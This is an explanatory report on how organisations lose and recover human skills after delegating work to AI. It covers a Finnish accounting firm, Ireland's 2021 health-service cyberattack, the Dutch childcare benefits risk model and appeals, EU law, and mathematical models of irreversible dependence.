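These efforts took about two years to produce a clear improvement. One accountant, Mary, said the whole process became clearer and she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. But the work also took more staff time. An accountant who had previously handled fixed assets on the side now spent most of her time on them, and the accounting manager complained about how much manual work they required when profit margins were so thin.

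The firm never went back to doing everything by hand. It later tried to automate the more repetitive steps in the new system, while expecting the accountants to understand the task. The team leader had previously told people what was right and wrong, but now the firm expected the team to have that knowledge itself and turn to the leader only as a last resort.

This account relies on the memories of a few people. Only three interviewees in the 2018 paper had worked with both the old system and the new one, and four in the 2023 paper had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody tested their skills before the program was introduced or after it was removed, so the research can't show how much they lost or whether they fully recovered it. The research also covers only one firm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that companies are reluctant to disclose this kind of problem, and a firm that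 had failed to recover might have been even less willing to let researchers in.

### What the recovery depended on

The accountants had old records, written rules and access to experts outside their team. Each made up for shortcomings in the others, and another organisation could easily lack one of the three.

The old records gave the accountants worked examples. Without them, the accountants would have had to buy much more help or reconstruct the method from the law, which says little about how to do the calculations. The records were also useful because tax officials and auditors had already had the chance to challenge them, which may not be true of an AI system's past decisions. But the records resolved only fairly simple cases and covered only clients who had been with the firm while the program was in use.

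Written rules meant there was a right answer to find, and the tax agency had the power and the incentive to look for errors. The agency's checks may have mattered most, because they were how the firm learned that anything was missing. If the accountants had been producing internal forecasts instead of tax reports, a forgotten step could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Many judgements that people now hand to AI, such as which job applicant seems most promising, have no rulebook and no outside agency that checks the results.

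Outside experts solved the urgent problem. The vendor's consultants understood the accounting as well as the software, because programming the rules required understanding them. A company that sells a general-purpose language model may employ nobody who can do the customer's work, since developers train such a model on examples instead of writing out the rules of each task. The customer would then have to look for experts in its own profession, and there might be few left if its competitors had automated the same task. Even in the Finnish case, the firm depended on a company it had just stopped buying software from. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that lost skills give a vendor more bargaining power.

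It also helped the accountants that consultants could calculate the two years of missing differences afterwards and correct the reports. A doctor who misses a growth cannot go back two years and remove it, so taking the same two years to recover would do far more harm in a hospital.

### A health service on pen and paper

A 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's public health service shows what happens when people have to take work back overnight. Staff lost ordinary computer systems, not AI, that held patient records and carried test results. They had kept their clinical judgement and handed over something closer to memory.

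PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the Health Service Executive (HSE), describes an attack on a health service with more than 130,000 staff and 54 acute hospitals. In the early hours of 14 May, criminals activated ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owners cannot open them, and the HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack. Managers later reported that the attackers had encrypted 80% of those systems. Staff lost email and networked telephones, and turned to mobile phones, fax machines and face-to-face meetings.

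Many staff went back to pen and paper straight away, which kept a basic service going. But more than half of Ireland's hospitals still cancelled at least some outpatient appointments, and five centres stopped giving radiotherapy. Staff in community clinics could not see which patients they were due to treat, how to contact them or what treatment they had already had. A doctor who remembers how to treat a patient may still be unable to do so safely without the patient's history.

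PwC found that the parts of the service that still relied on paper records were arguably the best prepared. Their staff were used to paper and their patients' records were in the building, so the finding doesn't by itself justify keeping up old working habits. A ward with no experience of working on paper might have managed nearly as well with recent printouts, which are much easier to maintain than a skill.

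People took the work back only temporarily, until the computers were restored. That recovery depended partly on luck, because six days after the attack the criminals published a link to the key that unlocked the files. The HSE's backup arrangements could restore single systems but were not designed to restore many at once, and PwC thought that without the key, recovery would have taken considerably longer and the HSE would probably have lost data. The HSE also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first. It had restored about half its applications a month after the attack, and 1,075 of 1,087 by 21 September, 130 days after the attack.

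According to a briefing by HHS, the US health department, complete recovery took four months, but that figure doesn't include the work created by keeping records on paper. During the attack, staff had given some patients temporary record numbers and written down results by hand. In December, they were still matching these notes to the patients' existing records. An organisation that plans to fall back on manual work therefore also has to plan how to enter the manual records into the system.

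### Companies that brought people back

Many companies now say they cut jobs too soon after adopting AI. Fortune (2026) cites an April 2026 study by the staffing firm Robert Half, in which three in ten employers had eliminated positions after introducing AI and later added them back. This figure counts positions, so it does not show whether the same people returned to the same work, or whether anyone had lost skills in the meantime.

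Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed its mind before skills could fade. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, it told the finance workers' union in July 2025 that it would replace 45 customer-service jobs with a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls to its staff. It reversed the decision a month later. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said it had not considered all the relevant factors and that the roles "were not redundant". It apologised and let the workers choose between keeping their roles, moving to another job at the bank and leaving.

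Here the return required little more than a decision, because the people who knew the work were still available. But The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports the union's national secretary as saying that the workers had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills. That may have made some of them less willing to stay, as happened with the accounting firm's expert.

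Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took back only a small part of the work. In December 2024 it said it had hired nobody for a year, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said soon afterwards that AI could already do every human job. By May 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting that he had admitted that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", and had promised to invest in human customer support. But Klarna still did not replace employees who left, and it rejects the word "reversal". According to Forkast, the company says that its AI assistant still does the work of more than 800 people, and that the new human staff are part of a trial of premium support.

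Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said in remarks reported by Transport Topics that the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Many of its most experienced engineers had left before the company made use of their knowledge, according to *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails* (Cabili, 2026). Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. They now lead troubleshooting sessions, look for faults before parts reach the factory and train junior staff, and they have reworked the AI tools.

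News reports often describe Ford's hiring of 350 engineers as rehiring people whom AI had replaced, which goes further than what Ford said. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* describes the 350 as a mix of new hires and rehires, and Fortune (2026) says that some came from suppliers. In Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*, Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, says the company had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers, which is different from dismissing them to replace them with AI.

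In June 2026, Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Its chief executive put the savings from fewer warranty claims and recalls at hundreds of millions of dollars. It is hard to say how much of this the veterans achieved, because the survey covers the whole car. A post reproduced by Transport Topics says that the largest improvement was in infotainment (the car's screens and entertainment software), and that improvement may have had little to do with people looking for faulty parts.

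Ford has not returned quality control entirely to people, and AI remains central to its plans. The company could come to rely on automation again with fewer veterans left to call back, so its best protection is probably the training that veterans are giving junior engineers now.

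## When people can no longer challenge an AI decision

The Finnish accountants learned of their mistake because clients and a tax agency complained. When an AI system helps decide on someone's benefits, job or credit, the person affected may be the only outsider who looks at the result. Appeals are then one of the main ways an organisation finds out that its decisions are wrong. If appeals stop working, the errors continue and nobody learns that people need to start making these judgements themselves again.

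### What a successful challenge needs

*Contestability* is the practical ability of affected people, staff or reviewers to challenge an AI decision and have it changed. Someone who loses a benefit, for example, needs five things to get it back:

- They know that somebody made a decision and that an AI system played a part in it.
- They can obtain the reasons and the evidence.
- A reviewer can judge the case without the system's help.
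- The reviewer has an independent standard to judge it against.
- The reviewer has the power to change the outcome.

The last three overlap with the requirements for returning any judgement to people. The first two matter here because the person harmed by the error is usually outside the organisation and may see only a letter.

People can keep a formal right to appeal an AI decision after the reviewers have lost the ability to judge it. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to assess disability claims and lets every rejected claimant ask for a review by a caseworker. In the first year, the reviewers have assessed thousands of claims themselves, and they overturn some of the model's decisions. Ten years later, the form and the deadline are the same, but the reviewers have only ever read the model's assessments. They can still check that the office entered the right income, but when a claimant's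 medical evidence conflicts with the model's assessment, they cannot tell which is right, so they uphold the decision. The share of successful appeals falls, and managers may take this as a sign that the model has improved.

Publishing how the model works would not fully solve this problem. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat opacity as partly dependent on the user. A system that an expert could understand may be opaque in practice to someone without the skill or time to examine it. If so, an unchanged system can become more opaque as its reviewers lose skill. Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about the military, want users of opaque systems to rely on well-trained practical judgement and intuition. Delegation may erode these abilities, so the remedy would work only where people keep practising them.

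Skilled reviewers may also fail to use their skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. An office can reduce this effect by hiding the system's answer until the reviewer has reached a conclusion, but only if its reviewers can reach one unaided.

### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a well-documented case in which challenges failed on a large scale. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for those on low incomes. About 583,000 households received this benefit in 2020, according to the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. *AI Debris* reports that a parliamentary inquiry found the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal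 in January 2021.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits service used a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits. The finance ministry explained the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, the model scored every new or changed application from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained errors. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications by hand as they had time for.

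The model's selections affected people immediately, even though it did not decide who was entitled to a benefit. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. People who had asked for an increase kept getting the old amount until an official finished the check.

The officials who checked applications did not know an applicant's score or the reason for it. This may have kept them from anchoring on the score, but it also meant that they could not tell a parent why the service had selected the application, or notice that the model was selecting certain groups.

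### How challenges failed

Parents had even less information. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked what they had done wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. The tax authorities often refused requests to see files and took two years to deal with complaints. Parents knew they had lost money, but not that a model had scored them partly on whether they were Dutch citizens.

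Official watchdogs also struggled to investigate the model. The national ombudsman looked into it but could not establish how it used nationality. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip-off about the use of dual nationality in April 2017 but did not report its findings until July 2020. According to Amnesty International, the authority said that the tax authorities had repeatedly misled it.

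Few people formally challenged the decisions. The benefits service later studied what happened to the people its model selected, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. Those selections led to 334 court appeals and 3,700 objections, roughly one objection for every 15 to 18 benefits reduced or stopped.

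The study also sampled files, including 100 childcare applications that the model had selected and for which officials then stopped the benefit. The service had sent 92 of these applicants a letter asking for information, and 88 of them gave no reply or an incomplete one. By law, the service should then have sent a reminder and waited for the new deadline to pass before stopping the payments, but it sent a reminder to only six of the 88.

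Thirty of the 100 objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of those succeeded. The error rate across all decisions may be lower than 70%, because people with strong cases are more likely to object. The successful challenges show that officials could still judge an application and correct the service's errors when somebody challenged them. The process usually failed earlier, because parents lacked the information they needed or never made a challenge.

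A parent could get a benefit restored by objecting, but could hardly challenge the selection. Parents who did not know about the model could not argue that it had treated them unfairly, and the officials handling their objections would not have known about it either.

### Harm from the law and harm from the model

Most of the financial ruin came from how the authorities applied the law. Until the end of 2019, officials could stop a childcare benefit and reclaim what they had already paid because a signature was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. This could leave parents owing tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, the authorities also assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could not repay in instalments. People had written these rules, and the rules would have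 done the same damage to a family officials picked at random.

Management made matters worse. According to Amnesty International, the authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, so they had an incentive to reclaim money whether or not the accusations were right. Staff also discriminated independently of the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

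The model influenced who went through this process. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022) reports that about 79,000 people went through a manual check after selection between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. The regulator ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. This discrimination and the delays to payments harmed even people whose benefit stayed the same.

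To separate the two kinds of harm, the benefits service's 2024 study compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that other checks had selected. It found no sign that officials treated the model's selections more harshly. The childcare files are more useful than the rent benefit files, because the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. Of 500 applicants selected by the model, 146 were recognised victims of the scandal, compared with 145 of 500 selected in other ways. These figures exclude a group that researchers had chosen because its members were recognised victims.

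This suggests that a check was about equally dangerous whatever had led to it. One limit of the study is that the service's own staff went through the files, although two outside professors reviewed the method and results. Another is that it compared one group of suspects with another, so it can't show how much better off people would have been if nobody had checked them.

Most victims seem to have come to officials' attention in some way other than through the model. About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected are recognised victims, while the state had already compensated 19,000 parents by June 2021. A better model would have spared some families and exposed others, but under the same rules, any method of selection would have led to ruinous repayment demands over small mistakes.

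### What remained after the model stopped

The service stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law.

By then the scores were being used more widely than parliament knew. In April 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that a screening team had added them to its assessments of suspected abuse and could pass them on to fraud teams. The service had also used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies. Four months earlier, the ministry had told parliament that the service's fraud investigations did not use the model. The consultancy PwC later found that sharing the scores with these outside bodies had not directly led to any reductions in benefits, so the wider use may have done limited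 financial harm. But someone appealing against the original decision would not have known that other files contained a score to remove.

Officials could also mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to a manual check. One purpose was to stop people from undoing the outcome of an earlier check. Officials added this mark to 233 of the 600 childcare files that the model had selected and 186 of the 600 files in the comparison group. The service has since deleted all marks more than a year old.

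Victor Frimpong's *AI Debris* distinguishes six kinds of "debris" that a withdrawn AI system can leave behind and gives a question for identifying each. The table lists these questions alongside the Dutch case.

| Kind of debris | Question | Dutch case |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution in general? | The scandal brought down a government |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? | In late 2024, the government had still not settled whether to compensate people for the model's use |
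| Capability | Could staff do the work competently without the system? | No evidence of loss, as officials had always checked the selected applications by hand |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | Risk scores had reached other teams' files |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | Marks set by officials kept sending people to manual checks |
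| Equity | Are particular people still bearing harm? | Some families waited years for compensation |

Frimpong's typology is conceptual. Nobody has tested whether different assessors would classify the same case the same way, or measured how often each kind of debris occurs. One of its two examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on Amazon's recruiters is an inference, because nobody has published evidence of what happened after the company dropped the tool. The Dutch example is better documented but contains an error. Frimpong writes that the model used dual nationality as a risk factor, but the Ministerie van Financiën says that the model scored people with Dutch and another nationality the same as people with only Dutch nationality.

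Frimpong also proposes a protocol for withdrawing a system. The organisation first preserves the system's outputs and decision logs. It then checks its records for contamination, keeps a channel open for appeals and names an officer responsible for any remaining harm. Frimpong acknowledges that the protocol requires organisations to produce the evidence most likely to be used against them. Regulators or large customers would therefore need to insist on it, and organisations that report their failures honestly would need some legal protection.

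### How the standard itself can disappear

An organisation can lose the means of telling whether any of its files are accurate. This begins when an AI output enters a record without a note of where it came from. "The model gave this claim a high score" becomes "high-risk claimant", and the next official takes it as a colleague's finding. If that official refuses the claim partly for that reason, the refusal is filed as a human decision, even though the model's score contributed to it.

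The next model may then learn from these files. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 claimants each, and one claim in ten contains an error in both. A model selects 300 claims in the first and 100 in the second for investigation, at random within each neighbourhood. Investigators find 30 errors in the first and 10 in the second. If the office treats every unchecked claim as correct, its files show an error rate of 3% in the first neighbourhood and 1% in the second, and a new model trained on them will learn that the first is three times as risky. The checked claims alone would show a rate of 10% in both, but the office can separate them out only if its records show which claims were checked.

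Retraining a model on its own selections does not always entrench a bias. The Dutch service trained its model partly on applications that the model had selected, but also on some chosen at random. The Ministerie van Financiën says that the nationality indicator lost influence over the years, as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The service removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

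Random selection of the examples could not correct their labels, however. Officials had labelled each application correct or incorrect under the strict rules of the time. The service sometimes lost documents that parents had sent, so an application could be labelled incorrect because of the service's own mistake. A model trained on such examples learns to predict which applications the service will reject, and these may differ from the ones that are actually incorrect.

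Comparison cases can also become unusable with age. Officials had decided most of the cases in the 2,400 Dutch files by hand. The staff who went through the files recorded which steps officials had taken, but did not judge whether the decisions were right. The service considered this impossible because the law and the available information might have changed since. It also could not reconstruct the original selections.

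Challenging a decision is harder in an organisation that lets AI decide everything, because it has no recent cases that people judged independently to compare it with. Old human decisions may help, but they are not always a sound standard. Amazon's hiring tool, for example, picked up its bias from ten years of hiring in which most of the successful applicants were men.

One safeguard is to have people decide a random share of cases without seeing the AI's output, and to record those decisions separately. An office that handles 100,000 claims a year and sets aside 1% would have 1,000 comparison cases. If people found errors in 10% of those, the 95% margin of uncertainty would be about 2 percentage points either way. That is enough to notice a large drift across the whole office, but not in a small group of claimants. The office has to keep sampling every year, because it cannot create missing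 cases later.

### Are automated decisions easier to audit?

Defenders of automated decisions can reply that human judgement was never easy to challenge. An official who distrusts foreigners may not admit it, or even know it. A model applies the same procedure to everyone, and an auditor can run it on thousands of cases or alter one detail of an application to see whether the score changes.

The Dutch case partly supports them. When analysts compared the people the model had selected with everyone who received the benefits, they noticed a second indicator linked to nationality. It measured how long a person had held a Dutch citizen service number, which the service used to judge how long they had been in the country. The ministry had not drawn attention to it in earlier letters to parliament. Such a pattern would be much harder to find in the judgement of several hundred officials.

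But that analysis appeared in April 2022, nine years after the model's introduction and more than two years after its last use. The ministry could not promise parliament a complete set of documents, because the service had never put most of them in a central archive. It approved the model's data protection assessment in March 2021, eight months after the model was shut down. Auditing was possible in principle throughout those years, but the people with access did not do it properly, and others who wanted to audit the model could not get access.

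Human decisions can also leave good records. Researchers could count the missing reminder letters because officials had kept files on each case. An audit of human or automated decisions also needs something to compare them with. The 2022 analysis could show that the model selected certain groups worryingly often, but not whether a particular parent should have been checked. Automation makes unfair patterns easier to find if the organisation keeps its data and lets outsiders examine them. It is much less helpful to an individual trying to find out whether their own case was decided correctly.

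### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If national law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

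These rights are strongest when no human takes part, so they are weaker in cases like the Dutch one, where officials decided every claim that the model selected. The service could have argued that none of those decisions was solely automated. The court partly closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But the Dutch officials never saw the scores, so a parent would probably have had to argue that the selection was itself a decision because it delayed their payment.

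The EU AI Act is broader because its rules for high-risk systems also cover AI that only assists a human decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults, avoid trusting them too much, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

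As of late 2026, most of this has not taken effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so its practical value probably depends on the same timetable.

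Neither law explicitly requires reviewers to stay able to do the work without AI. EU data protection authorities came closest in guidelines they adopted in 2018, under which a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change a decision and should consider all the relevant data. One could read that as requiring a reviewer who can judge a case unaided, but the guidelines set no test of that ability and no minimum amount of practice, unlike the rules for pilots and reactor operators. An organisation could meet much of the AI Act's requirement for competence by training its reviewers thoroughly in how a system works, even as they forgot how to assess a claim. Mitchell and colleagues make a related criticism, that such frameworks describe overseers' duties but include little on whether overseers can realistically perform them.

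### Asking people to explain the work

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 meant to ensure that people understand the results they submit. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names, and must supply a video of an author explaining each one. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

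Mathematics has an advantage over benefits offices here because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, and people or proof-checking software can verify it independently even if the author understands none of it. The field could still lose people who can explain why a result holds, whether it matters and what to try next. Reviewers' time is also under pressure, as the public list of submissions had reached 1,665 by November 2026, compared with about 800 at the two previous editions.

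A video is a modest test of understanding. An author could have an AI system write the script and then memorize it, and explaining a proof is easier than finding one or spotting a mistake in it. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, though they would take more of the reviewers' time. A benefits office could apply the idea with little effort by asking the caseworker who signs a refusal to explain it to the claimant in person, without the system's text, and to answer questions about the evidence.

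## Mathematical models of irreversible dependence

If reviewers in a benefits office can no longer judge claims themselves, the office could withdraw the AI and let them relearn. Nobody has followed people for long enough after a withdrawal to see how often this works. Several researchers have therefore built mathematical models of how skill grows and fades and how people decide whether to delegate, and used them to calculate what happens over a long period. These models can show the conditions under which a loss of skill would be permanent, but not whether those conditions hold in practice.

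Park and colleagues make the strongest claim, that a society which delegates judgement to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. Their equations don't support this, though they show another way dependence could become irreversible.

### Two equations

The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The equations give the rate at which each changes over time:

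dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How fast people learn from practice |
| β | How fast they forget when they delegate |
| ε | A small capacity to start learning from nothing, for example through teaching |
| K | The AI's capability, on the same scale as H |
| γ | How strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's capability and their own |
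| δ | Social pressure to delegate when others do |

The first half of the capability equation describes learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn more slowly as they approach full competence (1 − H). They also learn faster if they already know something (H + ε), because new skills build on old ones. The second half describes forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more and when they have more to forget.

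In the delegation equation, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. Social pressure can only increase delegation.

### Two stable states and the point between them

A population in this model ends up in one of two stable states. In one, people are fully capable and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the other, they delegate everything and have no capability left (H = 0, D = 1). A population close to either state moves towards it.

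Between the two lies a dividing point, where capability and delegation are both steady but the slightest push sends them towards one state or the other. To find it in a simple case, suppose there is no social pressure (δ = 0) and let α = 0.05, β = 0.02 and ε = 0.01. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Delegation then holds steady only when people are exactly as good as the AI, so H = K. Capability holds steady when learning balances forgetting, which happens when

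D = α(H + ε)(1 − H) / [α(H + ε)(1 − H) + βH]

For an AI with K = 0.5, the learning term is 0.05 × 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.01275 and the forgetting term is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so D = 0.01275 / 0.02275, or about 0.56. For an AI with K = 0.9, the same calculation gives about 0.20.

People as good as the weaker AI can therefore delegate 56% of their tasks without getting worse, while people as good as the stronger one can delegate only 20%. Someone near full competence has little left to learn and a lot to forget, so they need more practice to maintain their skill. If people delegate slightly more than their limit, their capability drops below the AI's, which gives them a reason to delegate even more.

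At K = 1, the self-reliant state stops being stable. AI already outperforms people at a growing number of tasks. For those tasks, full dependence is the only long-run outcome in the model, unless something other than performance, such as a rule, limits how much people delegate.

### How long relearning takes

Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from complete dependence takes roughly 1/(αε), or 2,000 time units with their values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. This estimate uses the initial learning speed, when capability is zero and rises by only 0.0005 per time unit. But learning speeds up as soon as capability rises above zero, and is almost twice as fast by the time capability reaches 0.01.

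The exact time follows from the capability equation. If the AI is gone, D = 0 and the forgetting term disappears, leaving dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). Solving this gives the time to get from a capability of H₀ to one of H₁:

t = ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁))] / (α(1 + ε))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from zero to 0.5 takes about 4.6/α, and going from 0.2 to 0.5 takes about 1.3/α. The stated timescale of 1/(αε) is 100/α, more than 20 times the longer of these. With α = 0.05, people starting from nothing reach 0.5 after 92 time units, and people starting from 0.2 reach it after 27.

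In Park and colleagues' sensitivity test, the recovery time fell only from 77.8 to 28.0 units, a 2.8-fold difference, when ε was raised from 0.01 to 0.25. The formula gives almost exactly these times for people who start at 0.01.

The paper also describes recovery as orders of magnitude slower than the original loss, but in the worked example recovery is somewhat faster. Under full delegation, capability takes about 230 time units to fall from 0.99 to 0.01, and without AI it takes about 168 to return to 0.99.

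The model's time unit has no fixed length, so the claim that recovery takes centuries depends on how fast people learn in a real year. If a unit is a week, 92 units is less than two years, and if it is a month, nearly eight years. Recovery from zero to 0.5 would take 200 years only if α were about 0.023 per year. At that rate, someone halfway to full competence who did all the work themselves would improve only from 0.500 to 0.506 in a year. Hardly any skill learned at work improves that slowly.

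The equations probably overstate the relearning time even for a given α, because they leave out savings, the tendency of people to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the equations, an expert who has forgotten almost everything has the same H as a beginner and relearns no faster than the beginner learns.

Capability that has reached zero stays there permanently only if ε is also zero, meaning that nobody remembers the skill, nobody can teach it and no usable records survive. Park and colleagues sensibly conclude from this that institutions should protect training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

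### Why people delegate again

The relearning times above assume that the AI stays unavailable. Suppose an AI with K = 0.9 fails for 92 time units and is then restored. By then people have recovered to 0.5, and they would have needed 135 units without any AI to reach 0.9. The AI is still much better than they are, so they start to delegate again, and they slide back into dependence unless their capability passes 0.9 before delegation has grown very far. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they still have a reason to delegate, and much less because they can't relearn.

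Holding delegation fixed confirms this. If people always delegate half their tasks, capability in the worked example settles at about 0.61, whether they start as experts or beginners.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) proves the same point for a different model. When a learner delegates a fixed share p of tasks, their skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the strength of skill decay. With Δ = 2, someone who delegates a fifth of their tasks ends up at 0.67 and someone who delegates half ends up at 0.33. Both would regain skill if they delegated less. Skill can settle at two different levels only when learners adjust how much they delegate by comparing the AI's results with their own. The dividing point is again where human and AI skill are equal, and a better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill.

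An employer could therefore break the cycle by setting a fixed share of work for staff to do themselves, or by making delegation less attractive. Huang and Vishnoi show that adding a penalty for delegation has the same effect on people's choices as making the AI less capable.

They also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI and uses it will eventually perform worse than if they had never used it. This result calls for more caution because it assumes that people who practise alone eventually become perfect and so overtake the AI. If the AI is better than the best people, those who use it may lose their skill but still produce better work while it is available.

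### When people copy each other

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people tend to copy whoever does better work. Unlike in Park and colleagues' model, people with the least skill relearn fastest. The population can still get stuck relying on AI, so relearning does not have to start slowly for dependence to persist. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models firms that invest in their workers' skills, and also assumes that workers with more room to improve learn more from practice. Their skill never falls to zero, even if they leave the work to AI in both of the model's periods.

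Lambiotte sets the value of an expert's unaided work at 1. A population of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than that. But once everyone depends on AI, they go back to working alone only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below about 0.32 in the main example. Between these two values, a population keeps working as it already does, so one that depends on AI stays dependent even if its work is much worse than what experts used to produce.

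The gap arises because the first people to give up AI have no skill left. Their work is poor, so nobody copies them, and many go back to AI before they have relearned enough to do well. Faster relearning makes it easier to return to human judgement. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49, but changing the speed of forgetting did not affect it.

Forgetting affects how easily a population gets stuck relying on AI. In one set of simulations, the value of AI-assisted work rose from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and then fell back to 0.6. Every simulated population returned to working mostly without AI when the higher value lasted 15 time units, but none did when it lasted 17. This threshold is around four months if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, and it is shorter if skills fade faster. Lambiotte did not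 fit the model to any data, so these results are not forecasts.

Recovery also depends on who still has the skill. Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In one example, skill held by people who worked without AI contributed about three times as much to a population's recovery as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill kept fading. A firm that knows only its staff's average score in a test without AI could therefore misjudge its chances of taking the work back.

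Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, show that treating everyone as average can exaggerate the trap. They first assumed that people who still worked alone were no more skilled than anyone else. A population could then get stuck at any value of AI between 0.33 and 0.92. When they accounted for such people staying in practice, the range shrank to 0.79–0.96. Similarly, Park and colleagues' equations predicted 46% to 152% more loss of capability than a simulation of separate individuals.

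### The threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues' best-known result comes from that simulation, which follows 100 people for 200 steps. What people learn and forget is partly random, and the AI is unavailable 5% of the time. Park and colleagues ran the simulation at 50 levels of AI capability and recorded how capable people were at the end.

| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end (H) |
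|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

In Park and colleagues' model, human capability falls most steeply at about K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. To estimate K for real systems, they divided AI scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025, so by this measure AI had passed the threshold by March 2023. But a medical exam score is weak evidence of how much of their work doctors hand over, and Park and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds.

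The threshold is also not a fixed property of AI. In the equations, the self-reliant state stays stable until K reaches 1, but Park and colleagues explain that in the simulation, chance fluctuations push people across the dividing line at lower values of K. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 starts out better than most of them, while an AI at 0.75 starts out worse. When Park and colleagues started the equations with people at 0.95 who delegated only 2% of their tasks, capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1.

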